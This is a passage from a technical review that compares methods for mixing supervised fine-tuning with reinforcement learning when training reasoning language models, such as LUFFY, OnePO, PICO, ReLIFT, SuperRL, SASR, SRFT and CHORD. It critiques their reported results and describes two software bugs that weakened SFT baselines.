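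The abstract reports a gain of more than 6.2 points on these non-mathematical tests over OpenReasoner-Zero, another group's RL-trained model, which averaged 51.6%. The reported gain of 6.4 points in mathematics is also over another group's model, Oat-Zero. Both models were trained on different data from LUFFY, so these margins do not isolate the effect of adding traces.

Yan and colleagues report that LUFFY's averages are significantly better than the baselines', using a test that repeatedly resamples the evaluation results. The test accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained. Extending one LUFFY run to 860 steps raised the non-mathematical average to 61.8%, but the mathematical average only to 50.4%. The on-policy run stopped at 500 steps, so some of the longer run's advantage over it may come from the extra training.

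LUFFY also beat on-policy RL in mathematics on other models, by 8.0 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the base model and by 5.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But when *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared LUFFY with simply running SFT before RL, LUFFY did better on two models and worse on a third.

Yan and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers to 1,000 held-out problems matched DeepSeek-R1's, using BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for shared word sequences. The model trained with on-policy RL scored 8.8, the LUFFY model 44.8 and the SFT model 57.5. The LUFFY model had therefore adopted much of its teacher's wording, but its answers to the mathematics tests were shorter than the SFT model's, averaging 2,832 tokens compared with 4,646.

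### A model that failed with on-policy RL

The most direct test of LUFFY on sparse rewards used the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and colleagues made two training sets. The Easy set contained 7,300 problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved within 2,000 tokens, and the Hard set contained 25,400 that it solved within 4,000, including the Easy ones. On-policy RL worked on the Easy set, but its training reward fell to zero on the Hard set. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

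We would expect this if a guaranteed success in every group restores the learning signal, but that may not be the whole explanation. Without a signal, the policy should stay where it started, whereas here the reward fell, and about 29% of the problems came from a set on which on-policy RL had worked. One possible cause of the drop is the small entropy bonus in Yan and colleagues' training recipe, which could push the policy towards randomness when many groups have zero reward.

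The evidence from the Hard set is also limited to training rewards. The Llama test scores that Yan and colleagues report come from models trained on the Easy set. The model trained with LUFFY averaged 13.2% on the tests, and the one trained with on-policy RL averaged 9.6%. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model averaged 17.1%.

### Gradient starvation

Later work returned to the weak push on unlikely tokens. In October 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, named the problem *gradient starvation*: the most informative tokens in a teacher's text contribute the least to the update. Their derivation covers both a real teacher probability and a constant. If $b$ is the number in the denominator, then

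$$\nabla_\theta \frac{\pi_\theta}{b} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{b}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

The factor $\pi_\theta$ remains whatever the value of $b$, and it makes the update tiny for tokens that the policy would almost never write. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) identifies a similar problem in training that adds new facts to a model. Its method drops the ratio and uses an ordinary supervised gradient scaled by the advantage.

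Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an invented drug, AHA-Medicine. The only prompt was a request for the most powerful medicine of 2026, and the teacher's answer included the drug's name but not the fact that it was made up. A model received a reward of 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1.0 for also identifying the drug as fictitious. With pure RL, the model never produced the name. With standard mixed-policy RL, the reward stayed near zero even though the answer was in the training data. SFT followed by RL raised the reward to 0.5 but no higher.

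Their own method, One-stage Policy Optimization (OnePO), reached 0.5 in seven steps and eventually 1.0. It makes two corrections to the teacher's tokens. The first replaces the denominator of the ratio with a floor of $c = 0.1$ whenever the token's old probability is lower than that:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\max(\pi_{\text{old}},\, c)}$$

Under ordinary GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 28%, a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.00128 before clipping stops the update. With the floor, it can rise to 0.128, but the ratio now starts at 0.01, which makes the gradient a hundred times too weak. The second correction multiplies the update by $c/\pi_\theta$, here 100, and treats this number as a constant when computing the gradient. Together, the two corrections give the token the same gradient as SFT, scaled by the advantage. Once the token's old probability reaches 0.1, neither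 correction applies and the update is the same as in ordinary GRPO.

In the drug experiment, the tokens in the name had an average probability of about 0.0009 at the start. After eight steps, the average was about 0.99 with both corrections and 0.001 without the second correction. The derivation leaves out LUFFY's shaping function, which would make the gradient at the starting probability about ten times stronger. The gradient would still be about a hundredth of SFT's, so shaping reduces gradient starvation but doesn't eliminate it.

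*RePO* (2026) attributes LUFFY's instability on hard problems to the need to convert the teacher's text into the student's vocabulary. This seems less likely than the explanations based on probabilities, because SFT on another model's traces requires the same conversion and routinely works.

### Retiring the teacher

Chen and colleagues identify a second weakness late in training. Because a teacher's answer never changes, it may keep pushing the policy to imitate the teacher after the policy has found something better. An earlier method, from *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradually reduced the weight on expert-guided attempts for all problems. OnePO decides separately for each problem whether to keep the teacher's answer, much as Nair and colleagues did for each action. It keeps the answer only if its reward is higher than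 that of every rollout in the group.

With rewards of 0 and 1, OnePO's rule keeps a correct trace only when every rollout fails. LUFFY would still reinforce the trace if six of the seven rollouts succeeded.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 medical tasks. Half were multiple-choice questions with verifiable answers. The other half were open-ended, and another model graded the responses against a list of criteria. The main test was HealthBench, which scores open-ended medical answers in a similar way:

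| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| OnePO | 65.4 |
| OnePO without teacher retirement | 52.7 |
| OnePO without the second correction | 57.3 |
| OnePO without the probability floor | 49.1 |
| RL without a teacher | 59.8 |
| The teacher itself (GPT-5 Chat) | 51.9 |

When the teacher was never retired, the model scored close to the teacher's own level and below the model trained without a teacher. Retiring the teacher once it no longer beat the average or the worst rollout gave intermediate results.

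These large effects may be smaller in mathematics. The medical teacher scored well below what the trained model eventually achieved, so its answers were often worse than the model's. In mathematics, a correct trace receives the highest possible reward, so no rollout can score above it. The cause of the harm is also uncertain. When a teacher's answer scores below the group average, its advantage is negative, and the update pushes the policy away from it. Some of the harm may come from those updates rather than the pull that Chen and colleagues describe.

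### Attempts that the student could have written

OnePO strengthens the training signal on unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues introduced a different method, PICO, in *When All Rollouts Fail*, also from October 2026. PICO tries to avoid unlikely tokens by obtaining a correct solution close to what the student might have written.

PICO steps in only when all eight rollouts fail. It then generates one more attempt by *joint decoding*, in which two models choose each token together. The student sees only the problem and the text so far. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct in all the experiments, also sees a correct solution. Each token requires four steps:

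1. The student lists its 50 most likely next tokens.
2. The teacher ranks its own candidates, and PICO takes the top $k$ of them that are also on the student's list. It starts at $k = 1$ and raises $k$ until the shared tokens hold at least 80% of the student's probability.
3. The student samples from the shared tokens, keeping their relative probabilities.
4. If no $k$ up to 20 reaches 80%, the student samples as usual, without the teacher.

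Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the teacher ranks the second token highest and the first token next. The second token alone has too little of the student's probability, but the first two together have 0.85. PICO excludes the third token, and the student picks the first with probability 0.71 or the second with probability 0.29.

Under the 80% rule, joint decoding can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1.25, but these factors multiply, so 31 such steps can make a particular sequence a thousand times more likely. Foster and colleagues found the same contrast between coverage for single tokens and coverage for whole responses. This compounding also limits the sense in which the attempts are compatible with the student. Late in training, the average divergence from the student was about 0.06 per token. At that rate, a typical 1,000-token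 attempt would be around $10^{26}$ times more likely under joint decoding than under the student alone.

If the extra attempt is correct, it replaces one of the failures and gets an advantage of +0.875, as LUFFY's trace does when every rollout fails. Unlike LUFFY, PICO knows the probability with which it sampled each token. If the allowed tokens held a share $Z_t$ of the student's probability, the importance ratio is

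$$\hat\rho_t = Z_t\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is a true ratio for each token, given the text before it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not correct for how the attempt reached that text and cannot account for tokens PICO ruled out. The two models must also share a vocabulary, which excludes the pairing of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen used in LUFFY's experiments.

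Joint decoding produced a correct answer for about 80% of the failed problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and 76% with Qwen3-8B-Base. On ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the figure was 36%. The mathematics rates may overstate how often the reasoning was sound, because the checker tests only the final answer and the teacher had seen the solution.

Wang and colleagues then compared the trained models, without the teacher's help, on four mathematics tests and two general ones. They also trained a third model on ALFWorld and a similar game about science experiments:

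| Model and tests | GRPO, % | LUFFY, % | PICO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, six tests | 27.9 | 29.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, six tests | 31.8 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two games | 67.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 |

LUFFY beat GRPO in all three cases, but by only about 2 points, and PICO led it by a further 2 to 5.

A variant in which the teacher wrote the extra attempt by itself provides the best evidence that closeness to the student matters. With the 4B model, the average on the four mathematics tests was 32.7% for GRPO, 33.8% for this variant and 37.2% for PICO. Most of the gain therefore depended on how PICO produced the correct attempt. Removing the importance ratio lowered PICO's average to 35.3%.

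PICO's extra decoding increased the average time per training step from 28.3 minutes with GRPO to 43.6 minutes. The share of groups with a learning signal rose by a similar proportion, from 57.2% to 91.9%. Wang and colleagues do not report a GRPO run with the same total training time, which would show how much of PICO's lead comes from the extra compute.

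## Switching between and weighting supervised and reinforcement updates: ReLIFT, SuperRL, SASR and SRFT

LUFFY trains on the teacher's solution with the RL objective, which weakens the update on the tokens the policy is least likely to generate. Several other methods keep the ordinary SFT loss and either alternate it with RL or add it to the RL loss within a single training run.

The hard part is deciding how much supervision to apply. In their survey, Wang and colleagues point out that RL fails when the model cannot produce a correct rollout, while SFT holds the model back once it outperforms its reference solutions. ReLIFT and SuperRL base the decision on whether any rollout succeeded, SASR on the size of the supervised gradient, and SRFT on the policy's entropy.

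### Which problems each kind of training helps

Before designing ReLIFT, Ma, Liang and colleagues compared SFT and RL on problems of different difficulty in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 8,000 problems, once with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces and once with RL, for 120 steps each. They tested both models on 1,000 other problems, sorted by how many of eight samples from the original model were correct. Easy problems had six to eight correct samples, Medium three to five, Hard one or two, and Hardest none.

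RL did better than SFT on the Easy and Medium problems, and SFT did better on the Hardest ones. RL raised accuracy in all four classes. SFT made more of the Hardest problems solvable, but the model then failed some problems it had solved before training. SFT lengthened answers in every class, whereas RL gradually lengthened them on Medium and Hard problems but not on the Hardest. The lack of lengthening on the Hardest problems is consistent with RL getting no learning signal from groups with zero reward.

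The classes are rough, because a model that fails a problem eight times may still solve it occasionally. Some problems also change class by chance, since a problem with eight unlucky samples will tend to do better the next time, even without training. Chance affects both runs equally, so it does not explain why SFT beat RL on the Hardest problems. The runs were short, at roughly one pass through the data for SFT and two for RL, and a longer RL run might have narrowed the gap.

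### Supervision when every rollout fails

ReLIFT trains mainly by RL, with eight rollouts per problem. When all eight fail, it puts the problem in a buffer together with a teacher's solution that reaches the correct answer. Once the buffer holds enough problems for a batch, 64 in the recommended setting, ReLIFT takes one SFT step on them and returns to RL. The loss for the SFT step is

$$L_{\text{FT}} = -\frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{t=1}^{|s|} H_t$$

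where $s$ is the teacher's solution, $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at token $t$, and $\alpha$ is 0.0001. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from becoming too certain of the text it is copying.

ReLIFT uses less supervision as the model improves. Early in training, many problems have no correct rollout, so the buffer fills quickly, but it fills more slowly later. Over a 600-step run, ReLIFT used 8,640 demonstrations, enough for 135 batches of 64. In these experiments, the demonstrations came from the 46,000 verified traces in the shared dataset, so using fewer of them did not save any work. A developer would save work by requesting solutions only when the model failed. Ma and colleagues argue that this is practical because a teacher model or a person could write the solutions while the RL update is running.

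ReLIFT averaged 52.6% on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, compared with 46.9% for pure RL and 50.9% for LUFFY. It took 30% more GPU time than pure RL. Its lead over pure RL was smaller on three other models, at 2.3 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Ma and colleagues also varied when the SFT steps happened and which problems they used:

| Training | Average, % |
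|---|---|
| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| SFT step after every eight RL steps | 49.1 |
| SFT steps on problems with at least one success | 45.5 |
| SFT step after every RL step, on the same problems | 23.8 |
| Pure RL | 46.9 |

The third row is the most informative because that variant kept ReLIFT's timing and changed only the problems. Supervision on problems the model could already solve led to slightly worse results than RL alone. The fourth row shows how damaging constant supervision can be.

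Another comparison, in which every RL update included an SFT loss, is less reliable. Its reported average is 48.6%, but its answer lengths on all six tests and three of its scores are identical to the SFT model's, which looks like a copying error.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SuperRL*, apply the same test to each problem but act on it immediately. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if any rollout for problem $x$ earns a reward and 0 if none does. The loss is

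$$L_{\text{SuperRL}}(x) = c(x)\, L_{\text{RL}}(x) + \bigl(1 - c(x)\bigr)\, L_{\text{SFT}}(x)$$

A problem gets an ordinary RL update if at least one attempt succeeds, and otherwise gets an SFT update on its reference solution. There is no buffer, so one batch can contain both kinds of update. The reference solutions include human-written ones and filtered output from stronger models.

Liu and colleagues trained models on five mathematics datasets and tested each model on seven. SuperRL beat pure RL in 24 of the 35 combinations, lost in 10 and tied in one. They also trained a model on HiTab, a set of questions about complex tables. The next table shows how each model did on test problems from its own training dataset, along with the number of supervised updates during training:

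| Training dataset | Supervised updates | Pure RL, % | SuperRL, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| MetaMath (augmented mathematics problems) | 40 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| LIMO (817 hand-picked hard problems) | 247 | 44.1 | 37.0 |
| HiTab (table questions) | 270 | 30.0 | 18.5 |
| PRM12K (mathematics) | 484 | 44.5 | 48.1 |
| OpenR1 (mathematics) | 728 | 17.4 | 19.7 |

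These gains do not closely follow the amount of supervision. The GSM8K model received only 19 supervised updates, yet it beat pure RL by 6.6 points on GSM8K and by 29.9 points on LIMO. So few updates seem unlikely to have taught it so much, so differences between runs probably account for part of the gain. The RL baseline is also uncertain. For the model trained on OpenR1 and tested on GSM8K, pure RL scores 57.0% in the main results but 37.7% on the smoothed training curve, while SuperRL scores about 74% in both.

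Liu and colleagues suggest that SuperRL did badly on HiTab because it ends supervision for a problem as soon as one rollout succeeds. The model may then move to RL before it has learned how to reason about tables. They attribute the LIMO result to the dataset's few hundred very hard problems, which offer too little variety for the model to learn much from the supervised updates.

SuperRL also tests an alternative gate that chooses RL only if some rollout has a positive advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1 and GRPO's group mean as the baseline, this differs from SuperRL's own gate only when every rollout succeeds. All the advantages are then zero, so the alternative gate applies SFT to a problem the model has already mastered. After training on OpenR1, the model with this gate scored 14.3% on GSM8K, compared with 73.7% for SuperRL. This agrees with ReLIFT's finding that the choice of problems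 for supervision matters a great deal.

An earlier version of SuperRL put reference solutions into the GRPO group, much as LUFFY does, but validation accuracy fell throughout training. That version used the log-probability of the reference solution, without LUFFY's shaping function, so it is not a direct test of LUFFY.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which chooses between SFT and RL in almost the same way as SuperRL. For each problem, it computes the share of correct rollouts, $P$, and uses RL if $P$ is above a threshold $\gamma$ and SFT otherwise. For Qwen models, $\gamma$ is 0, which gives SuperRL's rule. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 2/8, so problems with one or two successes in eight also get SFT.

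On the six mathematics tests in the shared setting, HPT averaged 52.7% and GRPO 43.1%. Yan and colleagues' RL run reached 45.5% with the same model and tests, and HPT's lead over that run would be about 7 points instead of 9.6. On MATH-500, the HPT model solved 58 problems that the GRPO model missed and missed 15 that the GRPO model solved. HPT also had the best overall results with 1,024 attempts per problem on the AIME and AMC tests, which suggests that the supervision widened the range of problems the model could solve. On Llama-3.1-8B, HPT averaged 18.2%, compared with 9.6% for RL and 13.2% for LUFFY.

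Lv and colleagues justify combining the two losses by deriving both from one objective:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl(R(x,y)\bigr) - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from, and $\mu$ sets how closely the policy should match it. The first term's gradient is the policy gradient, and the second's is $\mu$ times the SFT update. They conclude that SFT and RL do not inherently conflict. But the formula shows only that adding the two gives a sensible objective, and their gradients can still point in opposite directions. If the teacher's solution and the policy's own successful solution start differently, making one opening more likely makes the other less likely. This may be what happened in the ReLIFT run that collapsed to 23.8%.

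### Supervision set by the size of the gradient

SASR, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Step-wise Adaptive Integration of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, chooses between SFT and RL for a whole training step at a time. It begins with 500 steps of SFT and records the norm, or overall size, of the gradient at the last of them, $G_{\text{warm}}$. At each later step, the probability of choosing SFT is

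$$p_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{G_{\text{last}}}{G_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, G_{\text{warm}}}$$

where $G_{\text{last}}$ is the gradient norm at the most recent SFT step and $\gamma$ is a constant, unrelated to HPT's threshold. A random draw then selects either an SFT step or a GRPO step.

These two gradient norms are the only training measurements the rule uses, so it ignores rewards and the success rate on any problem. The abstract mentions monitoring the policy's divergence from the initial distribution, but the algorithm never computes this directly. Chen and colleagues treat the gradient norm as a stand-in for it, because the gradient of the SFT loss is also the gradient of the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the policy. This is a loose substitute, since the norm measures how steeply the divergence changes with the parameters, not how large it is.

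With $\gamma = 1$, the first step after the warm-up has a 50% chance of being SFT. If the norm later falls to a quarter of its warm-up value, the chance drops to 20%. Because $G_{\text{last}}$ changes only on SFT steps, it then takes five steps on average to update.

Chen and colleagues tested SASR on three tasks, with a different small model for each. One was Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Their controls included a version that lowers the chance of an SFT step along a fixed cosine curve:

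| Task and model | Untrained, % | GRPO, % | Cosine schedule, % | SASR, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.8 | 55.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 14.6 | 17.0 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3 | 9 | 39 | 42 |

SASR's large leads over GRPO are not very convincing. On GSM8K, GRPO left the model worse than before training, which suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. GRPO's learning rate was twenty times the one Ma and colleagues used for RL. The cosine schedule is a better comparison for testing the gradient rule, and SASR leads it by only 0.8 to 3 points. The last two test sets have 500 problems each, so a 3-point lead on either amounts to 15 problems.

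The experiments also test sparse rewards imperfectly, because Chen and colleagues rewarded correct formatting separately. A group with no correct answer could therefore still provide a learning signal.

### Supervision set by entropy

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, avoid switching by applying both kinds of training in every step. For each problem, the policy writes eight rollouts and the dataset supplies a teacher's trace, $y^*$. The loss is

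$$L_{\text{SRFT}} = w_{\text{SFT}}\, L_{\text{SFT}}(y^*) + L_{\text{RL}}(y^*) - w_{\text{RL}}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y^+)\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y^-)\bigr)$$

where $y^+$ is a correct rollout and $y^-$ an incorrect one. The first term is ordinary supervision. The second treats the trace as another member of the group, as LUFFY does, but without the shaping function. The last two terms make correct rollouts more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Two of the weights depend on the policy's entropy, $H$:

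$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\, e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\, e^{H}$$

The update treats both weights as constants, so the policy cannot lower its loss just by changing its entropy to adjust them.

| Entropy $H$ | Weight on supervision | Weight on correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

When the policy's entropy is low, SRFT gives more weight to the teacher's text, which may contain something new, and less to the policy's own successes, because reinforcing those would lower entropy further. When entropy is high, it reduces supervision to limit the disruption from unfamiliar text and reinforces the policy's successes more strongly to make its choices more consistent. The entropy describes the policy as a whole, so SRFT does not increase supervision specifically for problems the policy fails.

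On five mathematics tests, Fu and colleagues report an average of 59.1% for SRFT in the abstract and 59.5% in the main results, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. The SRFT averages differ because the AMC score is 72.2% in one place and 74.3% in another.

Lv and colleagues could not reproduce SRFT's 10-point lead over RL using their own implementation, which they wrote because the official code was not public. On the same five tests, their scores average 49.9% for SRFT, 48.9% for GRPO and 58.9% for HPT. Their version may have missed an important detail, but until someone reproduces the original result, it is weak evidence for the method.

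Fu and colleagues also tested the entropy weights by replacing each with a constant 1. The average fell by 4.0 points when they replaced the supervision weight and by 2.9 when they replaced the weight on correct rollouts. But a constant of 1 is at least twice the supervision weight and up to ten times the other weight, so the drop may come from using too much supervision or reinforcement overall. A constant of about 0.3 for supervision would have been a better test of whether adjusting to entropy helps.

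### Schedules, token weights and hints

CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, also adds the two losses:

$$L_{\text{CHORD}} = (1-\mu)\, L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\, L_{\text{SFT}}$$

One version, CHORD-μ, lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then keeps it there. The other, CHORD-φ, keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the supervised loss on each token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token. This weight is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

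Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already has its own way of answering. On AMC, pure RL scored 52.1%, CHORD-μ 60.8% and CHORD-φ 62.5%. On AIME 2025, the scores were 8.5%, 17.9% and 17.2%, in the same order. In a separate tool-use experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, CHORD-φ scored only 1.4 points higher than pure RL.

These results complicate the argument about gradient starvation. For a token with a probability of 0.001, CHORD-φ's update is only about a tenth as strong as LUFFY's, yet CHORD-φ scored 9.7 points higher than LUFFY on AMC. Some unlikely tokens carry information the model needs, such as the name of the invented drug in the OnePO experiment. Others may only reflect the teacher's writing style, which a model with an established style doesn't need.

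Zhang and colleagues also tested SASR on these tasks. It scored higher than pure RL on AMC and AIME 2025 but lower on AIME 2024 and tool use. This mixed result is probably a better guide to SASR's value than its large leads over a weak baseline.

In the CHORD experiments on mathematics, supervision and RL used different problems. When the model produced no correct rollout for an RL problem, it was therefore not shown a solution to that problem, and any benefit from supervision had to carry over from the 5,000 problems that had demonstrations. UFT combines supervision and RL differently, using hints from partial solutions to guide the model's exploration, according to Fu and colleagues.

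### Two problems under the four rules

Suppose the policy attempts two problems eight times each and solves the first zero times and the second four times. Assume that only a correct answer earns a reward, that the policy's entropy is 0.5, and that SASR's gradient norm has fallen to a quarter of its warm-up value, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Method | No correct rollout | Four of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
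| ReLIFT | No RL signal; the teacher's solution goes into the buffer for a later SFT step | RL only, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 |
| SuperRL | SFT on the reference solution in the same step | RL only, with advantages of +1 and −1 |
| SASR | 20% chance of an SFT step; otherwise GRPO with no signal | 20% chance of an SFT step; otherwise GRPO with advantages of +1 and −1 |
| SRFT | SFT at weight 0.30, RL on the trace with an advantage of +2.83, and a push away from all eight rollouts | SFT at weight 0.30, RL on the trace with an advantage of +0.89, and pushes towards four rollouts and away from the other four |

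ReLIFT and SuperRL apply supervision to the first problem and leave the second to RL. They differ mainly in timing. By the time ReLIFT's buffer is full, RL on other problems may have changed the policy so that the model no longer needs the solution. SuperRL does not have this delay.

SASR gives both problems the same chance of supervision. It samples no rollouts on an SFT step, so it cannot measure which problem is harder. If the model fails to solve a problem in a GRPO step, that problem cannot receive supervision until a later pass through the data.

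SRFT gives SFT the same weight on both problems, but its RL term pushes the model about three times as hard towards the trace for the unsolved problem. On the second problem, the loss as Fu and colleagues write it gives incorrect rollouts a weight of 1 and correct ones only 0.16, so the model learns more from avoiding incorrect answers than from repeating correct ones.

One lucky success can greatly change a SuperRL update. If one of the eight attempts at the first problem had succeeded, supervision would have stopped for that step. In LUFFY, one success among the seven rollouts would only have lowered the trace's advantage from 0.875 to 0.75.

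### Forgetting, changes in style and sensitivity to settings

Supervised updates can undo gains from RL. When Fu and colleagues applied SFT to a model they had already trained with RL, its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 49.4% to 37.4%. The same kind of supervision on the base model gave an average of 47.3%. They also found that SFT changed token probabilities throughout an answer, whereas RL changed only a small share of them. This may be why SFT can easily disturb skills unrelated to the training problem.

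ReLIFT probably limits the damage by taking small, infrequent supervised steps. Their learning rate is 0.000001, one-fiftieth of the rate in Ma and colleagues' ordinary SFT run. SASR's occasional SFT steps, by contrast, are meant to keep RL from erasing what the model learned during the warm-up. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between forgetting and stagnation, because too much SFT stops the model from finding anything better than the demonstrations.

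Imitating a teacher's style can lower a model's accuracy even when the teacher's solutions are correct. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's traces, accuracy on MATH-500 fell during the first few epochs, rose above its starting level, and then declined slightly. They call these phases shift, readapt and overfit. In the first phase, the model has begun to write like the teacher but cannot yet complete a long solution. SFT trains it only on the teacher's text, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes.

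Answer lengths show how abrupt the change can be. On mathematics problems, the original model averaged 659 tokens and the teacher 6,132. After one epoch of SFT, the model averaged 9,966 tokens, and its AMC score had dropped from 43.8% to 42.5%. CHORD-μ ended at 6,081 tokens, nearly the teacher's length. CHORD-φ ended at 2,444 and scored slightly higher on AMC, so most of the gain evidently did not require copying the teacher's full style. On tool use, one epoch of SFT lowered the overall score from 46.2% to 34.0%.

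The methods also depend on settings that researchers have to tune. In ReLIFT, raising or lowering the entropy coefficient from 0.0001 significantly reduced accuracy. In shorter runs of 400 steps, halving the buffer threshold from 64 to 32 cut the average on five mathematics tests from 49.0% to 41.1%, probably because SFT steps came too often. Allowing problems with up to two successes into the buffer similarly lowered the average to 40.3%, but also raising the threshold to 256 brought it back to 49.1%.

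Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed $\mu$ without token weights could do worse than pure RL. Even a value as small as 0.02 brought no significant improvement. They also tried lowering $\mu$ automatically as rewards rose, which worked but needed a lot of tuning. HPT uses a different threshold for each model family, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their settings for SASR vary by task.

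Liu and colleagues describe SuperRL's switch as free of hyperparameters, but the switch depends on the number of rollouts. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five rollouts in their standard setting fail 59% of the time, so the problem usually gets SFT. With 64 rollouts, all of them fail only about 0.1% of the time, so the same problem almost always gets RL.

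## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

*SFT-then-RL* is a simpler alternative to hybrid methods that uses the same problems and teacher. A developer fine-tunes the base model on the teacher's traces, then runs ordinary RL without the teacher. This also addresses sparse rewards, because the fine-tuned model should already solve many of the problems when RL begins.

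The hybrid papers report that combining the two stages works better than running them in sequence. Fu and colleagues present SRFT as a replacement for two-stage training. Yan and colleagues report 50.1% for LUFFY on the six mathematics tests in the shared setting, and *MOER* lists 48.2% for SFT-then-RL in the same setting. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT runs. With the bugs fixed, SFT-then-RL beat all five hybrids in the shared setting on mathematics.

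### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

A batch of 64 long traces rarely fits in GPU memory, so training software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and updates the parameters once using the sum. The optimizer, which turns the summed gradient into a parameter change, also takes up a lot of memory, so DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can keep it in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. With this option on, DeepSpeed passed the optimizer only the first micro-batch's gradient and dropped the rest.

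If each GPU works through eight micro-batches per update, seven-eighths of the traces have no effect, so three passes through the data supply only as many gradients as three-eighths of a pass. The total gradient is also too small, but the Adam optimizer used in these runs largely corrects for this by rescaling gradients, so the lost data was probably the main problem.

The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 with *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to correct another error in how the library added up gradients across micro-batches. In the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, Limozin notes that a comment on the 2024 change had already pointed out the problem. After the repair, gradient sizes match those from two optimizers that stay on the GPU.

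### A loss averaged over unequal batches

The other bug concerns the SFT loss, which should be an average over all the response tokens in a batch. Some software instead averaged the loss within each smaller batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one small batch has 1,000 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5. The correct and faulty results are

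$$\frac{1000 \times 1.0 + 4000 \times 0.5}{5000} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{1.0 + 0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

In the faulty version, a token in the short batch counts four times as much as a token in the long one. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so the error would give them too little weight. The same distortion arises when several GPUs each average their own share of the data.

Limozin and colleagues explain that SFT software inherited this calculation from pretraining, where the two averages agree because every batch is packed with the same number of tokens. They found the bug in two popular training programs, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, and in early versions of a third, verl.

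### Why the baselines suffered and the hybrids did not

The hybrid methods run in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, but their SFT baselines used other software. LUFFY's instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, use OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed for the SFT baseline, and Ma and colleagues used Llama-Factory for ReLIFT's. The optimizer bug could therefore lower the SFT scores without affecting the hybrids. The loss bug was also present in early versions of verl, so Limozin and colleagues also fixed it in their own runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT.

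They measured each bug's effect by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the shared dataset, with three runs per version. The scores are averages over MMLU-Pro and five of the six mathematics tests (all but Minerva):

| SFT software | Average, % |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, as an independent check | 53.8 |

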